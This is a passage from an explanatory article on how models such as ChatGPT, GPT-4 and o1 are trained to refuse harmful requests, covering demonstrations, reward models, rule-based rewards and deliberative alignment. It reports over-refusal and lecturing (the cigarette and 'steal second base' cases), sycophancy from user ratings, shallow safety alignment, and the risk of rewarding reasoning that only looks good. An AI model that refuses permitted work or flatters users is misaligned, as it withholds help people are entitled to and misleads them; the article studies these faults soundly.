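The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities in its column, and its loss is the sum of the losses. The model goes from almost never giving this exact refusal to giving it about three times in four. A probability of 0.90 for a refusal's opening is high but realistic. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that five safety-trained models had probabilities of 0.52 to 0.92 of opening with one of 22 refusal phrases.

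Like the pre-training loss, the formula doesn't measure harm, so the model would learn to comply just as readily if the trainer had written the forged note. The formula also compares the model's output with one particular wording, so answering "Sorry, I won't do that" doesn't lower the loss, even if it is an equally good refusal. Ratings can reward a good refusal in any wording.

Developers train models on refusals and ordinary answers together. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples. This share was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

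### InstructGPT learned to follow instructions, not to refuse

ChatGPT's training method comes from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who were good at recognising and responding to sensitive content. The researchers tested this partly by grading candidates' written answers to delicate prompts.

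The project used three datasets.

| Dataset | Training prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Comparisons, for the reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of several answers |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

The contractors wrote most of the prompts for the demonstrations, and users of OpenAI's public test page supplied the rest. Fine-tuning the largest model on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1/740 of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. The fine-tuned model answered requests instead of continuing their text. After the largest InstructGPT model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

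The results on toxicity were much weaker. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence, sometimes a rude or violent one, and had it write the rest with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, or with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic tool called the Perspective API then scored the completions. These are the average scores for the largest models, where a higher score means more toxic text.

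| Instruction | GPT-3 | After demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, though the average toxicity score fell by less. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions.

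The model trained only on demonstrations did not become more toxic than GPT-3 in this way. The increase came with reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that the contractors preferred. This does not show that the demonstrations taught restraint, because that model's completions also followed least well from their prompts, and the researchers suspected that many were very short or broken.

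OpenAI had not tried to teach refusal at this stage and left it to later work. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted during training, the contractors put helpfulness first. Labellers tagged only about 0.9% of the training prompts in the demonstrations as sensitive. Even the instructions for the final evaluation, which put more weight on harmlessness, counted sexual or violent content as a problem only if the user hadn't asked for it. The InstructGPT paper described the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

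A model can therefore learn to follow instructions very well without learning that it should decline some of them. In November 2022 OpenAI said ChatGPT could "reject inappropriate requests". It said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but had collected the data slightly differently. ChatGPT most likely learned to refuse because, in its examples and ratings but not in InstructGPT's, refusal was the right answer to some requests.

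### How a few thousand examples cover requests nobody wrote down

The model can generalise from demonstrations because, while learning to predict text in pre-training, it formed internal patterns that correspond to subjects such as fraud or pornography. Fine-tuning changes internal numbers that the model uses to process every request. A demonstration that makes the model more likely to refuse a request for a forged doctor's note therefore also makes it somewhat more likely to refuse requests that activate similar patterns, such as one for a forged prescription.

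This explanation fits recent experiments with very small datasets. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model, s1.1-7B, refuse effectively. They concluded that safety training may mainly activate knowledge the model already has. The model is an imperfect test of this idea because the ten examples may have revived earlier safety training. Its developers built it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already gave safe answers in 82.8% of the same tests.

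In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) started from base models instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, for example, responds to terms related to pornography. They looked for features that were active more often on harmful prompts than on general ones. Then they repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new features per word.

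A 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked eighth because it touched on fraud, legal loopholes and accountability. A 212-word request for help justifying violent protests ranked 18,773rd. Most of it was harmless background, and its one harmful idea appeared three times.

The final dataset has 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that look harmful. The team compared it with much larger datasets by fine-tuning the same models on each. After training on a random 2,400 examples from a dataset called TRIDENT-Edge, a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters gave unsafe answers to an average of 2.3% of harmful test prompts. Training on all 19,000 examples lowered that only to 2.0%. Both versions also refused about half of the harmless test prompts. The version trained on the team's own 2,400 examples gave unsafe answers to 4.4%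 of harmful prompts but refused only 28% of harmless ones.

Li and colleagues rank their dataset first because their overall score combines the two kinds of error, but a developer who cared only about unsafe answers would choose TRIDENT-Edge. The choice of examples mattered far more than an eightfold increase in their number. After training on WildJailbreak's 262,000 examples, the same model still gave unsafe answers 10.8% of the time, and training took 289 GPU-hours instead of about one.

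*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning models. Training on 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, chosen by the paper's selection method, gave about the same safety as training on the whole set. Reaching that level took 5,616 examples when another language model chose them and 21,566 when they were chosen by fixed rules.

Small datasets don't always work. In exploratory experiments for *Every Sample Counts* (2026), training on 30,000 examples did not generalise, so the researchers switched to 330,000 prompt-response pairs in 14 safety categories. They were training the model under a different kind of constraint, which may explain some of the difference. Most of these experiments also used models with seven to nine billion parameters, so they don't show how many examples ChatGPT needs, but they make it plausible that OpenAI's models first learned to refuse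 from thousands of examples rather than millions.

Training a model to refuse can also damage its other abilities. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on short, direct refusals, its rate of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They suspected that accuracy fell because the examples were written in a style too unlike the model's own. When they had the model rephrase the examples before training on them, accuracy recovered to 48.7% and the safe-answer rate was still 96.3%.

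### Where generalisation fails

A request may resemble the demonstrations in meaning but take a different form. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the model was sensitive to small changes in wording. The model might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. Rewording a request can also change whether ChatGPT refuses it.

The length of the training prompts also matters. When Li and colleagues stopped correcting for length, their method selected longer prompts. The resulting model coped better with elaborate attempts to get round its training but worse with simple harmful questions, because it had seen too few of them.

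#### Other languages

More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. The model could still follow some instructions in other languages, and the researchers give the example of a story it wrote in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. It often replied in English to instructions in another language, however. These were selected examples, not a measurement, and they concern following instructions rather than refusing them. A model could understand a request in French and still be less likely to refuse it than the same request in English, if nearly all the refusals it was trained on were in English.

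OpenAI had already recognised the problem in *Improving language model behavior*, which describes fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow chosen values. Its open questions include how the method would apply to other languages and how well it would work on the prompts people actually write.

#### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model can also generalise too far. If every training example containing "steal" ends in a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing any request that contains the word. It might then refuse a question about baseball, such as "How do I steal second base?"

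*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) presents evidence for this mechanism. The researchers extracted "refusal triggers", the features of harmful training requests that a model had learned to associate with refusing. The model was more likely to refuse harmless requests that were closer in meaning to these triggers, and this pattern persisted when the researchers rephrased the requests. They detected refusals mainly by keywords, which can miss a polite evasion, so the exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern.

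Some over-refusals are harder to explain. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples from SafeLM, a safety-trained model. The model declined a request involving a trip to Japan because a Shakespearean style would not be "appropriate", and it declined to design a nappy advertisement because the product was for children. In the second case, it had probably learned that sexual content involving children is dangerous, and extended this to everything connected with children.

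ChatGPT made errors like this from the start. *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* (Albergotti, 2023) described one of them. Two weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't and failed to refuse when it should.

Adding more refusals to the training data won't by itself stop a model from refusing harmless requests, and may make the problem worse. Li and colleagues report that Bianchi and colleagues found more over-refusal once the safety data passed about 2,000 examples. A better remedy is to add near misses, harmless requests with alarming wording, paired with helpful answers. If the dataset includes requests about both stealing a car and stealing second base, the model has to use more than the word "stealing" to decide whether to refuse. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) instead trained models to reflect on a request's safety before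 answering. Compared with models given standard fine-tuning, these models wrongly refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe.

### How deep the learned refusal goes

Safety training may change little beyond the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this "shallow safety alignment". The researchers compared token probabilities at each position in an answer between models with and without safety training, and found that the differences were concentrated at the start. They also found that making stock refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training made it nearly as safe as a model with it. A model could therefore do well in ordinary safety tests having learned little more than how to begin a refusal.

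The loss function helps explain why. In the worked example above, "I" and "can't" account for 6.21 of the total loss of 7.05, or 88%. The remaining words add little because even a model with no safety training will usually finish the sentence correctly after those two. Training makes its largest changes to the opening because that is where the loss can fall most.

Later work suggests the same. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first word of refusal typically appears within the first 20 tokens of an answer. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), researchers compared token probabilities in safety-trained and base models to identify the tokens most important to safe behaviour. They preserved much of a model's safety during later training on other tasks by concentrating protection on those tokens.

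Longer demonstrations might produce deeper refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used an existing model to explain how and why each harmful request was harmful, and these explanations replaced flat refusals as the target answers. The researchers removed empty or malformed answers and checked samples from every category of harm. A base model would not have predicted many of the words in an explanation of several sentences, so more of the loss falls after the opening. The model being trained then has to learn something about the harm itself to predict the rest of the answer.

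## Learning to refuse from ratings

A demonstration contains one good answer and no bad ones. A model trained on the forged-note example learns a courteous way to decline, but the example doesn't show that a sneering refusal, or the forged note itself, would be worse. Ratings can show this, because people compare good and bad answers that the model wrote.

Ratings also make better use of people's time. Most people can compare a few short answers faster than they can write a good one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at once to speed up the work. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, whereas writing a demonstration produces one example.

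Ratings can't replace demonstrations, though, because people can only rate answers the model produces. If it never writes a short, polite refusal, training can't reward one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company therefore added machine-written demonstrations of the refusal style it wanted before starting GPT-4's reinforcement learning.

### From rankings to scores

OpenAI took conversations between ChatGPT's trainers and the model, picked one of the model's messages at random, and had the model write several alternatives for the trainers to rank.

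A ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, which the reward model supplies. To build InstructGPT's reward model, the researchers started with a language model they had already fine-tuned. They removed its final layer, which normally produces the word probabilities, and trained the model to output a single score for a request and an answer. They used a reward model with six billion parameters, rather than the 175 billion of the largest chat model, because training one that large could be unstable.

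For one pair of answers to a request $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two answers' scores into the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$.

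Suppose a rater prefers a polite refusal to a forged doctor's note, and the reward model scores the refusal 1.2 and the note −0.3. The difference is 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that the rater prefers the refusal, and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, with larger changes when the reward model has the order wrong.

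The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The InstructGPT researchers shifted the scale so that labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

The reward model is itself a product of supervised learning, with the answer that a person chose as the correct output for each pair.

InstructGPT's researchers also tested whether reward models predict the preferences of people whose ratings were not used in training. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained the models on ratings from four and tested them on the fifth. The models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time for the group left out of training and 72.4% for the groups included in it. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a much higher score was hardly possible.

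### Training the chat model against the scores

In the last step, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the chat model to earn higher scores from the reward model. The training maximises the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chat model now gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It grows as an answer becomes more probable than it used to be, and the constant $\beta$ sets its strength.

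The objective has a known best solution, in which the odds between any two answers equal their starting odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r / \beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their scores. Suppose the starting model forges the note four times for every refusal. With the scores above and $\beta = 0.5$, training should multiply the odds of refusing by $e^{3}$, or about 20, so the model would refuse five times for every forgery. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is over three million, so the model would almost never forge the note.

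A weak penalty for drifting from the original model amplifies the reward model's mistakes as strongly as its correct judgements. If a reward model gave slightly high scores to any answer that opens with an apology, a chat model trained with almost no penalty could end up apologising in every reply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies this problem in an artificial setting, where one "gold-standard" reward model replaces the human raters and a second learns to imitate it. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, optimising against the imitation raises the gold-standard score roughly with the square root of the drift and then lowers it, so early drift brings most of the benefit.

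The penalty keeps the text close to ordinary language, but it can't correct a reward that favours the wrong text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an example from OpenAI. Raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. A programming error then reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured whatever the raters had disliked. A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing coherently. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

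### Where ratings go wrong

#### Disagreement

The labellers for InstructGPT disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. OpenAI's own researchers disagreed about as often in an earlier project on summaries. The InstructGPT team collected only one label for most comparisons, so it could not tell a difference of opinion from a careless choice. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) notes that longer answers demand more concentration from raters and may lead to more errors.

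When raters disagree, the reward model learns a weaker preference. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer a plain refusal to one with an explanation. The average loss is lowest when the reward model gives the plain refusal a 0.80 probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. The reward model then represents the average rater, and the preferences of the other 20 affect it only by reducing that difference.

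Ratings also depend on who the raters are. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. In a later OpenAI experiment on requests about self-harm, some annotators favoured answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

The InstructGPT team at first asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped this vague question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. The labellers then answered narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained sexual or violent content.

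#### Outdated labels

Raters follow the guidelines in force at the time, so a policy change can make their ratings outdated. If OpenAI decides that ChatGPT may now explain how car thieves exploit keyless entry, every earlier comparison that favoured refusing to do so would still train the model to refuse. The company must then find and relabel those comparisons or collect new ones, which takes far longer than editing the policy. Relabelling also exposes more people to unpleasant material. For sensitive content, OpenAI has used contractors' systems that require breaks and show images blurred or in greyscale.

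#### Refusing too much, and lecturing

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) traces two opposite faults to incomplete instructions for labellers. A model might give advice on committing crimes, or refuse innocuous requests and hedge excessively. When a user asked an early version of GPT-4 where to find cheap cigarettes, it replied that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products" and lectured the user about smoking. This was an over-refusal, because cigarettes are legal for adults.

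Raters can unintentionally make a model too cautious. The InstructGPT researchers told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that this was partly why the model hedged. One question was what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, and the model's answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Reward models can also learn preferences that are stronger than people's, or that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features of answers, such as verbosity, had an average correlation of 0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models, but −0.12 with those of people. A reward model that favours length for its own sake could easily score a long, moralising refusal above a short one.

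*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the most extreme case of over-refusal. The OpenAI team first trained a model on human safety ratings in the usual way. It got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. The annotators knew the policy well, but their instructions hadn't specified how often to include a refusal among the answers to a harmless request. Only a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal as an example of a bad answer. Across the whole dataset, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model scored an unnecessary refusal almost as high as a helpful answer.

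These safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The team found the fault in them only after the full reinforcement learning run, so such mistakes waste a lot of compute. The team repaired the ratings by adding a low-ranked refusal to the answers for every harmless request.

In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. The company's early assessment was that this change, combined with others, had weakened the main reward and made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The problem was flattery rather than refusals, but users have an obvious reason to press thumbs-down when ChatGPT declines their request, even if it was right to decline.

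### GPT-4 and the 82% figure

For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI kept the human ratings and added a second source of reward, which it called a rule-based reward model. This was a copy of GPT-4 that was given an answer and a written list of descriptions, called a rubric, and chose the description that fit the answer. One rubric had 18 descriptions. The first was of a refusal consisting only of an apology and a statement of inability. Others described harmless answers, answers with harmful content, and refusals that gave reasons. In training, GPT-4 earned a reward for refusing requests known to be harmful and for not refusing requests known to be safe.

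Most of the requests came from real users who had consented, and the others came from testers and language models. OpenAI also had its models rewrite disallowed requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and used the grader to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them. These serve the same purpose as the near misses among the demonstrations. The released version of GPT-4 answered the cigarette question with suggestions such as discount tobacconists and duty-free shops, though it still warned about smoking at the beginning and end of its answer.

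OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) reported that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 82% in handling disallowed requests. OpenAI tested both models on challenging prompts meant to elicit unsafe answers and counted how often each behaved incorrectly, so the figure applies to difficult prompts, not ordinary conversations. Readers could mistake it for an 82% drop in all the hateful, harassing, violent or adult content ChatGPT produced, because it appears immediately after a statement that OpenAI did not permit such content.

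| Test | Reported result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Requests for disallowed content | 82% less likely to respond than GPT-3.5 |
| Sensitive requests, such as medical advice and self-harm | Followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often than GPT-3.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings | Toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |

The 82% figure also doesn't isolate the effect of ratings or rules. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had filtered erotic text from its pre-training data, collected new demonstrations and used findings from more than 50 outside experts who had tested the model for weaknesses. Any of these could have contributed to the improvement. The figure measures progress between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI has since replaced both models and changed its training methods, so the figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT complies with disallowed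 requests today.

### Rewards from written rules

In October 2023 OpenAI wrote that some of its newer methods let people describe the rules a system should follow instead of grading examples. The following year, Mu and colleagues published a more developed version, called rule-based rewards. Their method differs from the GPT-4 rubric mainly in asking the grader many small questions instead of one large one, because the team had found that language models judge specific points more accurately than a whole policy.

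#### How the method works

The team began with a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, which assigned each kind of request one of three responses. A request for criminal instructions called for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement of inability. A user's wish to self-harm called for a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. The third response was to comply, for example when a user asked for a summary of a historical crime or the classification of sexual text.

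The researchers then split the desired behaviour into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply", "uses judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". The grader, another language model, output yes or no for each proposition, and the researchers used its probability of outputting yes as a number between 0 and 1.

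Finally, they added a weighted sum of these numbers to the ordinary reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \phi_i.$$

$R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings, $\phi_i$ is the grader's number for proposition $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The sum also included five numbers for the overall class of the answer, from ideal to disallowed, bringing the total to about 20 numbers.

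The following table applies a shortened version to three answers to the request for a forged doctor's note. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the reward | Weight | Short refusal | Refusal with a lecture | Forged note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | – | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| States an inability to comply | +1.0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Uses judgmental language | −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
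| Contains disallowed content | −3.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Total reward | | 1.12 | 0.04 | −1.42 |

When the responses are scored on helpfulness alone, the forged note ranks first, the refusal with a lecture second, and the short refusal last. The rules reverse this order. They also penalise lecturing directly, which a reward model can do only if it has been trained on enough lectures with low ratings.

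The weights come from training on pairs of answers whose correct order the policy determines. For each pair the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}}\big),$$

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Without the rules, the pair of short refusal and forged note has a loss of $1 + 1.50 - 0.20 = 2.30$. With them, the refusal leads by 2.54 points and the loss is zero. Because this loss stops falling at a lead of one point, training has no reason to make the rules any stronger, and the helpfulness score can still influence matters such as writing style. The team also tried weights set by hand. Those models generally refused more harmless requests, though some were safer.

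A language model wrote the answers used to fit the weights. For a request that called for a hard refusal, it wrote one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer containing the disallowed content. There were so few weights that fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the wording of the grader's questions. When a policy changes, OpenAI can edit the propositions and refit the weights instead of collecting thousands of new ratings.

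#### What the experiment found

Mu and colleagues compared three models about the size of GPT-4. They trained one only for helpfulness, one with additional human safety ratings (after the repair described above), and one with rule-based rewards. Researchers then judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
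|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a low value in either one lowers it sharply. The model trained on human ratings refused about 15% of harmless requests. One asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, and the model apologised and declined, while the other two models answered. All three refused to explain how to create a bomb, but the helpfulness-only model added several sentences about dangerous weapons and its own role, so the team classed its refusal as judgmental.

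The F1 ranking treats the two errors as equally serious. It places the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, above the one trained on human safety ratings, a ranking few people would accept for requests about bombs or child abuse. Only 70 requests in the evaluation called for a hard refusal. A larger test used 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier from Meta, judged 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's answers safe, compared with 98.8% for human ratings and 95.2% for rule-based rewards. The rules clearly reduced over-refusal, but the model trained with them gave unsafe answers about four times as often as the one trained on human ratings.

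All three models had similar scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. One reward model had learned from human safety ratings to favour refusals, and adding the rules to it reduced over-refusals by 16%. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data reduced over-refusals by 10% and also improved safety. Companies with many old ratings may find this especially useful, since they can correct the ratings' effects without discarding them.

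The method depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, while the smallest managed 43.8%, which is worse than random guessing on yes-or-no questions with balanced answers. Chat models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. Training on a larger share of requests that called for refusal made the model safer, but also made it refuse more often when it shouldn't.

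Rules of this kind suit behaviour that people can break down into clear statements. They are less useful for judging whether an essay is good or whether a violent scene serves its story. Mu and colleagues also warned that using a language model as the judge instead of people reduces human supervision and could magnify the model's biases.

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. The propositions had to fit OpenAI's idea of a good refusal at the time. A perfect hard refusal contained only an apology and a statement that the model couldn't comply, so the offer to help write to a manager in the forged-note demonstration would have counted as a flaw. OpenAI dropped the strict choice between complying and refusing when it introduced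 safe-completions with GPT-5.

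## Training the model on the text of the policy

With rule-based rewards, OpenAI gave its written rules to the grader but not to the chat model. The chat model learned only which of its answers scored well, so it had to infer the policy from those scores.

In December 2024 OpenAI presented deliberative alignment, a method that trains the model on the text of the policy itself. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) describes how the company used it for the o-series, its first models to write a chain of thought before replying. It attributes many earlier failures to models having to answer immediately, however difficult the request, and having to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. A model trained with the new method uses its chain of thought to recall the relevant rule and work out how it applies.

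### How a policy becomes training data

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) shows that people still write the rules. For each safety category, such as erotic content, violence or illicit behaviour, OpenAI has a detailed policy specification that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones. Style guidelines cover the wording of the reply. The paper reproduces part of a specification for illicit behaviour, which sorts content into five grades from K0 to K4. Under K1, the model may summarise, classify or historically describe material that contains criminal advice. It must refuse to give advice that facilitates nonviolent wrongdoing (K3) or violence (K4).

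The specification for one category runs to between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, and all of them together would exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. The researchers therefore used the full text for the category a prompt belonged to and summaries of the rest. Training then had four steps:

1. The researchers gave a reasoning model a user's prompt together with the policy, and told it to cite the relevant passages before answering. This model had learned to be helpful but had received no safety training. It produced a chain of thought that discussed the policy, followed by an answer.
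2. A judge, which was also a reasoning model with access to the policy, scored each result several times. The researchers counted only the lowest score and discarded the results that did badly.
3. They removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the original model on the remaining text: the user's prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.
4. In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answered more prompts without seeing the policy. The judge, which could still see it, scored the answers.

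In one of the paper's examples, a user asked o1 how to make a convincing disabled parking placard. In its chain of thought, o1 classed the request as forgery, noted that the policy disallowed such instructions, and decided to refuse. It replied in one short sentence, as the style guidelines still required. The guidelines ruled out even suggesting that the user consult a professional.

Counting only the lowest score makes the filter strict, because one run of the judge may miss a flaw that another catches. If each run independently had a 70% chance of catching a flaw, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time ($0.3^3 = 0.027$). Repetition doesn't help if the judge misapplies the policy in the same way every time.

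This process doesn't require people to write or rate answers. The researchers wanted to depend less on human labelling because fewer people are qualified to check a model's answers as its abilities grow. Some prompts do have a label for the ideal response, which may come from a person or a model and may be wrong. The researchers gave these labels to the judge as the opinion of "another AI" and asked whether it agreed, so that it would consider them without relying on them too heavily.

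### Why deleting the policy makes the model learn it

OpenAI wants the model to learn the policy, so it removes the text from the prompts before fine-tuning. A model that could always read the policy in its prompt would not need to remember it.

Let $x$ be the user's prompt, $z$ the policy, $c$ the chain of thought and $y$ the answer. The starting model wrote $c$ and $y$ with both $x$ and $z$ available. Fine-tuning then minimises

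$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x),$$

in which $z$ no longer appears.

Suppose a chain of thought contains the words "instructions for forging documents are disallowed". With the policy in the prompt, the model can almost copy them, so it might give the phrase a probability of 0.60, for a loss of 0.51, and training would change little. Without the policy, the probability might be 0.001 and the loss 6.91. Training can reduce that loss only by adjusting the model's internal numbers until a question about forged documents is enough to make the rule probable. Researchers call this technique context distillation. It is similar to students writing out answers with the textbook open, then practising them with it closed.

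The model must also predict several sentences that connect the request to a rule, so the refusal it learns may be less shallow than if it were trained on a short reply alone.

Guan and colleagues contrast this with Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the revised answers but not the criticisms, so the model is not trained to reason about the principles.

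The judge reads the chain of thought when filtering examples, but not during reinforcement learning. The researchers hid it then to reduce the risk of encouraging deception, because a model scored on its reasoning could earn rewards by writing reasoning that merely looked good.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The paper compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that answers without a chain of thought. Higher scores are better in every row.

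| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult real requests for disallowed content, answered safely | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreaks, counting only the most effective tenth for each prompt | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Harmless questions with alarming wording, not refused | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Permitted requests to translate or otherwise transform disallowed text, not refused | 0.28 | 0.89 |
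| Replies about self-harm that follow the style guidelines | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The large gain on transformation requests suggests that o1 could apply an exception to a rule. In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a sentence that requested a story about a man having sex with a goat. The chain of thought contained the ban on sexual content involving animals, then the exception for text supplied by the user, and alternated between the two before ending with the exception. The model translated the sentence and did not write the story.

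These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 was also more capable in other ways. The self-harm row is particularly unfair to GPT-4o, because OpenAI rewrote the style guidelines after training it. OpenAI had also trained o1-preview, an early version of o1, before the rewrite, and it scored 0.01. The increase from that score to o1's 0.92 is better evidence of how well OpenAI could train a model on a revised policy without asking people to relabel thousands of old answers. That comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI had not used the judge's scores in o1-preview's reinforcement learning.

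To measure the effect of each training step, the researchers trained variants of a smaller model, o1-mini. Using safety data in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning worked best against disallowed requests and jailbreaks, while using it in only one gave intermediate results. In this experiment, safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

They also tested showing an untrained model the policies when it answered, using summaries because the full texts would not fit. This model followed the policies less well than the fully trained variant, especially the guidelines on style, and in many cases less well than the variant given only safety fine-tuning. Making the model read pages of policy before every answer would also slow down responses, though the great majority of requests are harmless.

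Another experiment checked whether the chain of thought referred to the right category of policy. It did so for 75% of prompts that called for refusal, compared with 27% for a model without safety training. However, the check was lenient enough to count a remark that "illegal content is not allowed" as a reference to the policy on illicit behaviour. The result is good evidence that the model learned which rules a request involves, but weaker evidence that it remembered their details.

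The team also tested whether refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, an open question since GPT-3. They removed every non-English and encoded example from one variant's safety data. That variant refused 69% of jailbreak prompts translated into other languages, compared with 68% for a variant trained on the full dataset and 44% for one without safety training. The English examples alone evidently worked about as well as the full dataset, but both safety-trained variants still failed to refuse nearly a third of the prompts.

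When the researchers let o1 reason for longer, it resisted jailbreaks better and followed the complicated style guidelines for medical and legal advice more closely. Its scores on most other tests hardly changed, perhaps because recognising a simple disallowed request and apologising for not helping takes little reasoning.

### The trouble with judging intent

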